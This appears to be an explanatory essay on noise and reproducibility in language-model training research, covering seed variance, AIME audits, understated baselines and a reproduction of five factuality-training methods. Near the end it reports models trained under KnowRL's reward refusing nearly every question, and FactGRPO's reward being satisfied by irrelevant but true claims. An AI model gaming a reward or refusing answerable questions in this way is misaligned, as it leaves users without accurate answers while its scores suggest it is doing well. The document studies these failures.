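With five seeds per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/5 + 1/5} = 0.63$, so the same gain of 2 points is 3.2 standard deviations. Equally good methods would differ by at least this much about 0.2% of the time if the researchers knew the standard deviation across seeds in advance, or about 1.3% of the time if they estimated it from the ten runs.

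More runs don't help if researchers report only the best one. The best of ten runs that differ only by chance scores, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Researchers who try ten settings for a new method and compare the best with a single baseline run should therefore expect an apparent gain of about that size even if the method does nothing.

Repeated runs can mean sampling new answers from one checkpoint, which measures noise in the evaluation, or training again with another seed, which measures how much the training itself varies. Retraining takes far more compute.

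### Near-identical runs in OpenThoughts-Agent

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenThoughts-Agent, a project that trains open models to fix software and work in a terminal. The team ran reinforcement learning three times from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, on the same short programming problems. Average scores differed between runs by at most 1.6 points on the core benchmarks and 2.0 points on other kinds of tasks. Reinforcement learning raised scores on the core benchmarks by about 5 points.

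The gain is probably real, but three runs are too few to estimate the noise precisely. The standard deviation on the core benchmarks was 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 5.0, assuming a normal distribution. The runs also exported the model at different training steps, and one used a different learning rate, so they weren't pure repeats. The paper describes $5 \times 10^{-6}$ as the exceptional rate, yet its hyperparameter table gives the same value for the standard recipe, so readers can't tell which rate the main run used.

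Scores on single benchmarks varied more than the averages. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, the model scored 6.7% before reinforcement learning and 13.5%, 8.6% and 12.4% after the three runs. A team with only one run could have reported a gain as small as 1.9 points or as large as 6.8. Two evaluations of the main checkpoint differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, and by about 11 points on a benchmark with 50 tasks.

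The project also compared eight training datasets. The best led to an average score of 21.7 and the next best to 17.4, a gap about twice the largest difference between the three repeated runs. The scores from third to eighth place all lie between 14.1 and 16.2, a range about as wide as that difference, so their order means little.

### Reasoning models on 30 questions

Much of the evidence for new reasoning methods comes from AIME, which has only 30 questions a year, so each one is worth 3.3 points of accuracy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine models with 20 seeds each. On AIME 2024, the same model's score varied by up to 15 points between seeds.

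Varying the sampling temperature between 0 and 1 also changed a model's average score by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five computing clusters changed its AIME average by up to 8 points, although chance alone could explain about half of that. Switching the evaluation software left one model's score at 26.6% but lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated published models with one software setup, ten seeds for the small benchmarks and a temperature tuned for each model. The table covers six models that their developers trained with reinforcement learning, starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions. That starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025. Each standard error is for the difference between two ten-seed averages, calculated from the published figures.

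| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | In standard errors | Gain on AIME 2025 | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 | 1.4 | +1.7 | 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | 2.6 | +1.7 | 0.7 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | 3.7 | +4.7 | 2.3 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | 3.2 | +8.0 | 3.7 |

The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for the Open-RS models on several benchmarks disappeared. Only DeepScaleR improved by about as much on the 2025 questions as on the 2024 ones. II-Thought and FastCuRL gained less on the 2025 questions, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting to existing benchmarks.

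However, one of their arguments is too strict. They plot the new models' averages against the range of single runs from the starting model and conclude that all the improvements fall within it. But an average over ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run, so a model can be better on average even if its average falls inside that range.

In another respect the standard errors are too small, because they measure only the variation between repeated answers to the same 30 questions. If a model with 28.7% accuracy answered 30 newly drawn questions once each, its score would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.287 \times 0.713 / 30}$, or 8.3 points. The ten seeds also use only one released checkpoint per method, so they can show that this checkpoint is better than the starting model, but not that retraining would produce another good one.

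DeepScaleR beat its starting model by 9.0 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt per question, but by only 0.2 points with ten. Its training mostly made it more reliable on questions the starting model could already solve in ten attempts.

The audit also covered the Dr. GRPO model that Liu and colleagues had reported at 43.3% on AIME 2024. It averaged 28.0% in the standardized evaluation. That drop is nearly five times the standard deviation between seeds, so sampling luck probably doesn't explain it. Liu and colleagues had taken one answer per question at temperature 0, and the settings may account for much of the difference. In the standardized evaluation, the untrained model averaged 20.7% on AIME 2024. The trained and untrained models were almost equal on AIME 2025, at 8.8% and 8.7%, but the trained model led clearly on MATH-500, by 79.4% to 64.3%.

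In their audit, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually improved base models. They consider instruction-tuned models, the versions post-trained by Qwen's developers, a stronger alternative, but their results are less one-sided. Qwen's instruction-tuned 7B mathematics model beat the Dr. GRPO model on four of six benchmarks but lost on AIME 2024 by 12 points. They name Open-Reasoner-Zero as the exception that won on every benchmark, but it won on five and scored lower on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems.

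The largest and most consistent gains came from supervised fine-tuning. OpenThinker2 reached 53.0% on AIME 2024, starting from a model that scored 12.3%. But it learned from solutions written by larger models, whereas reinforcement learning mostly uses the model's own attempts. The result therefore supports that training recipe, but it does not show that supervised fine-tuning is the better algorithm when both methods have the same information.

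### Starting scores that were too low

A gain can also look large because the starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, comparing each paper's score for the untrained model with scores from Qwen's developers or from Hochlehnert and colleagues (Prabhu worked on both audits). Most of the papers reported a starting score that was much too low, and some trained models scored lower than the untrained model did when it was evaluated properly.

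*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or favored wrong answers. The paper gave the model's starting score as about 49%, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The table adds each reported gain to 49% and compares the total with 64.3%.

| Reward during training | Reported gain | Approximate final score | Lead over 64.3% |
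|---|---|---|---|
| Correct format only | 16.4 | 65% | 1 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70% | 6 |
| One training example | 24.4 | 73% | 9 |
| Incorrect labels | 24.6 | 74% | 9 |
| Majority vote of the model's answers | 26.5 | 76% | 11 |
| Correct labels | 28.8 | 78% | 14 |

Random rewards achieve about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards when measured from the original starting score, but less than half when measured from the higher one. After training for format alone, the model scores almost the same as the untrained model does under a better evaluation. This fits the audit's suggestion that much of the training taught the model to work with the evaluation's format. The gap between random and correct rewards is about 7 points with either starting score.

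This calculation has a serious weakness, because the final scores come from one evaluation and the higher starting score from another. If the second evaluation would also have raised the trained models' scores by 15 points, the original gains would be intact. Testing the starting and trained models in both evaluations would show whether the gains hold, but that requires the trained weights. Chandak and colleagues did not run this test, but they ask researchers to release their checkpoints and the model's answer to every question. Their audit is therefore good evidence that the size of the gains is uncertain, but weaker evidence that the methods failed.

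Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the audit, gives likely causes for some of the other low scores. Some papers used temperatures near 0, and one scored the untrained model on GSM8K using an answer format that the model often failed to follow. In a paper on training with a single example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the same untrained model. That baseline would cut the gain from about 38 points to about 22, but this comparison also mixes results from different evaluations, so the same caution applies.

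### Results that hold for one model family

The random-reward result also depended on the model. According to the paper's summary, rewards that worked for Qwen often brought no improvement for Llama 3 or OLMo 2. Researchers who tested only Qwen could easily have concluded that reward accuracy hardly matters in general.

The training algorithm may be part of the explanation. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested two algorithms on a problem with two actions that were equally good on average. REINFORCE, the standard policy gradient method, behaved as expected, but GRPO increasingly favored whichever action the model had preferred at the start. If a model's preferred way of solving a problem is usually right, strengthening that preference could raise its accuracy even when the rewards carry no information. A model whose preferred way is usually wrong would not benefit. The experiment shows that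 GRPO can have this bias, but a two-action problem can't show how much of Qwen's improvement came from it.

Other surprising claims may have similar limits. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) lists several, including that one training example can replace a whole dataset and that training only on wrong answers can match more elaborate methods. It attributes the conflicting conclusions about these claims to how well a model already fits the task. Testing such claims on a second model family is therefore as important as running a second seed.

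### Rebuilding five factuality methods

The most detailed recent reproduction is *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026). It rebuilt five methods that train models to make fewer false statements, first in a setup close to each original paper's and then in a shared one. None of the five reproduced in full.

FLAME fine-tunes a model partly on its own answers and then uses DPO with pairs ranked by factual precision, the share of claims that evidence supports. FactAlign uses KTO with labels for whole answers and single sentences. KnowRL uses GRPO and rewards a refusal more than a wrong answer. FactGRPO uses Dr. GRPO to reward supported claims. FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer, writes that estimate into the prompt and trains with PPO.

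The team recorded which parts of each pipeline they kept, replaced or left out.

| Method | Faithful | Substituted | Missing or reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 70B model, full fine-tuning, all four variants | Both reward models, the retrieval system and the judge | Some of the supervised data |
| FactAlign | gemma-2b, three iterations, batch size of 16 | A newer version of the test prompts | General-domain training data |
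| KnowRL | Supervised stage, learning rate and adapter rank | A commercial judge that may have changed | Base model left unspecified in the released code |
| FactGRPO | Base model, supervised data and learning rate | LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 400 of about 3,700 steps |
| FAITH | Four of five stages | Newly estimated knowledge states | Final correction stage, and most of the PPO prompts |

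Amatya and colleagues asked the teams behind all five papers about discrepancies between the papers and the released material. Only the FAITH team had replied by the time of writing. They supplied the data for the missing correction stage and confirmed that the stage's Llama 3 configuration was lost.

The next table gives the main published and reproduced results. F1@100 combines precision with the number of supported claims, up to 100.

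| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography score compared with standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, F1@100 gain after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, SimpleQA accuracy of the released checkpoint | 1.92% → 4.56% | 2.00% → 5.71% |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
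| FAITH, precision gain from PPO | +1.20 | +0.33 |

The team counts FLAME's factuality gain as reproduced. The reproduced FLAME scored 2.6 points higher than standard supervised training followed by DPO, but standard DPO had lowered the score. Compared with the supervised model alone, the reproduced FLAME gained only 0.3 points, against 3.2 in the original paper.

FLAME's win rate measures how often an AI judge prefers its answers to those of the standard model. The original judge, a version of GPT-4, is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the published measurement of 51.2% exactly, and the team used a newer version. FLAME's developers did not release their checkpoints, so the team could not score the original models with the new judge. The team's lower win rate could come from the new judge, the replacement reward models or chance in a single training run.

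FactAlign's released checkpoint did improve on its starting model, by 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.2) when the team scored both on the same prompts in one session. This pairing was necessary because two evaluations of one model on a smaller set had differed by 1.5 points. The failed retraining was done without the general-domain data, and leaving out those data also lowered the score slightly in the original paper. This suggests that the gain depends more on the missing data than on the new loss. Regenerating the test's prompts in 2026 also changed the score of identical weights by about 19 points.

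KnowRL's released checkpoint closely reproduces its published result, but the accuracy measure leaves out refused questions, so accuracy rose even though the model gave fewer correct answers. Of 500 questions, the starting model answered 449 and got 9 right (2.00%). The trained model answered only 35 and got 2 right (5.71%).

A correct answer gets a reward of 2, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering gets $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ on average, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below two thirds. The released configuration also used a learning rate ten times as high as the paper's. Runs with this configuration ended with the model refusing nearly every question, while refusals stayed near 0.2% during training in a run with the paper's settings and supervised stage.

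The FactGRPO and FAITH results are harder to interpret. The FactGRPO run used about 11% of the published training steps and trained only an adapter, so its small gain is weak evidence about the full method. FAITH's PPO stage also ran on only part of the data. The resulting model almost never refused to answer, although the knowledge estimator had marked 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown, depending on the dataset.

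### One model and one set of tests

For the shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA and evaluated the resulting models in the same way. GPT-4o graded short answers, and VeriScore, which extracts claims and checks them against web search results, scored long ones.

| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA questions declined | Supported claims per biography | Biography precision |
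|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No factuality training | 41.6% | 3.4% | 81.2% | 12.0 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 3.2% | 85.1% | 10.6 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 3.2% | 81.3% | 11.7 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 3.2% | 82.2% | 11.3 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 5.2% | 41.4% | 10.1 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 0.4 | 37.4% |

No method was significantly better than the original model on any measure in the table. FAITH has the highest biography precision because its answers are only about three words long. FactGRPO has the highest SimpleQA accuracy, but it attempted three times as many questions as the original model. Although FactGRPO is meant to reduce false statements, it answered 53% of all questions wrongly, compared with 15% for the original model.

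Most of these changes came from the supervised stage. The later preference or reinforcement learning stage changed short-answer accuracy by at most 0.7 points. FAITH's supervised data consist of very short answers, and training on them had already cut the average length of its biographies from 274 words to 3.

The study also compares DPO and KTO, which train on fixed data, with PPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which train on new completions. Neither approach outperformed the other. But the final stage hardly changed the models, so the experiment could not have revealed much difference between the algorithms.

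Small improvements could also have gone unnoticed. The reinforcement learning stage of FactGRPO corrected 38 TruthfulQA answers and spoiled 42. With 80 changed answers, the corrected ones would have to outnumber the spoiled ones by about 20, or 2.4 points of accuracy, to pass a 5% significance test. The team trained each method only once in this setup, so they couldn't estimate the variation between training runs.

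### Rewards and judges that miss the point

FactGRPO's main reward is $S/(1+T)$, where $T$ is the number of claims in an answer and $S$ is the number that the evidence supports. A supported claim counts even if it is irrelevant to the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 out of a possible 1. The reward also has a relevance term, but it adds at most 0.1.

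VeriScore has the same gap. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on other long answers. With those claims removed, FactGRPO had a statistically significant gain of 1.7 points on biographies in a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims. The measure treats 20 supported claims as complete. When they raised that number to 23, the gain was no longer significant.

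Changing the judge had a larger effect than most of the training. Labels from an open model, gpt-oss-120b, differed from GPT-4o's on up to a third of the TruthfulQA answers. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the original model scored 46.6% instead of 41.6%, and FLAME came out slightly ahead of FactAlign, which had ranked first under GPT-4o. FactGRPO and FAITH showed large losses under both judges. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points and moved FactGRPO from just below the original model to significantly above it.

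Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims to test VeriScore. Among the claims on which they agreed, 97% of those VeriScore had accepted were supported, but only 65% of those it had rejected were unsupported. The tool therefore probably makes answers look less accurate than they are. This error affects a comparison only if it is more common for some models than for others, and 300 claims across six models are too few to tell.

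### Whether shared code is fair

A shared setup can favor some methods over others. Of the five methods' original papers, only FactGRPO's used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model. FactGRPO also trains on verdicts from VeriScore, the tool that scored the long answers. Its advantage on those answers is therefore weak evidence that it is the best of the five, but its losses on TruthfulQA are more convincing because they occurred despite a favorable setup.

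FLAME trains a model on its own answers because learning unfamiliar facts from outside text can encourage false statements. For the shared comparison, however, Amatya and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on answers that Llama-2-70B had written for their earlier reproduction. FLAME was designed to avoid training on another model's answers, so the result does not establish whether FLAME as published would do better.

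Copying each method's settings from its paper doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since the developers tuned most of them for other models. Giving every method the same number of tuning runs on the shared model would be fairer. Hochlehnert and colleagues did something similar for evaluation when they chose the best temperature for each model, but tuning the training takes far more compute. Amatya's team spent 547 GPU hours on the FLAME reproduction alone.

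The choice of library can also favor one method over another, as the differences between verl and Oat in the FP16 study suggest. Repeating the closest comparisons in a second library, with several seeds and the same tuning budget, would show whether the ranking comes from the methods or from the code.
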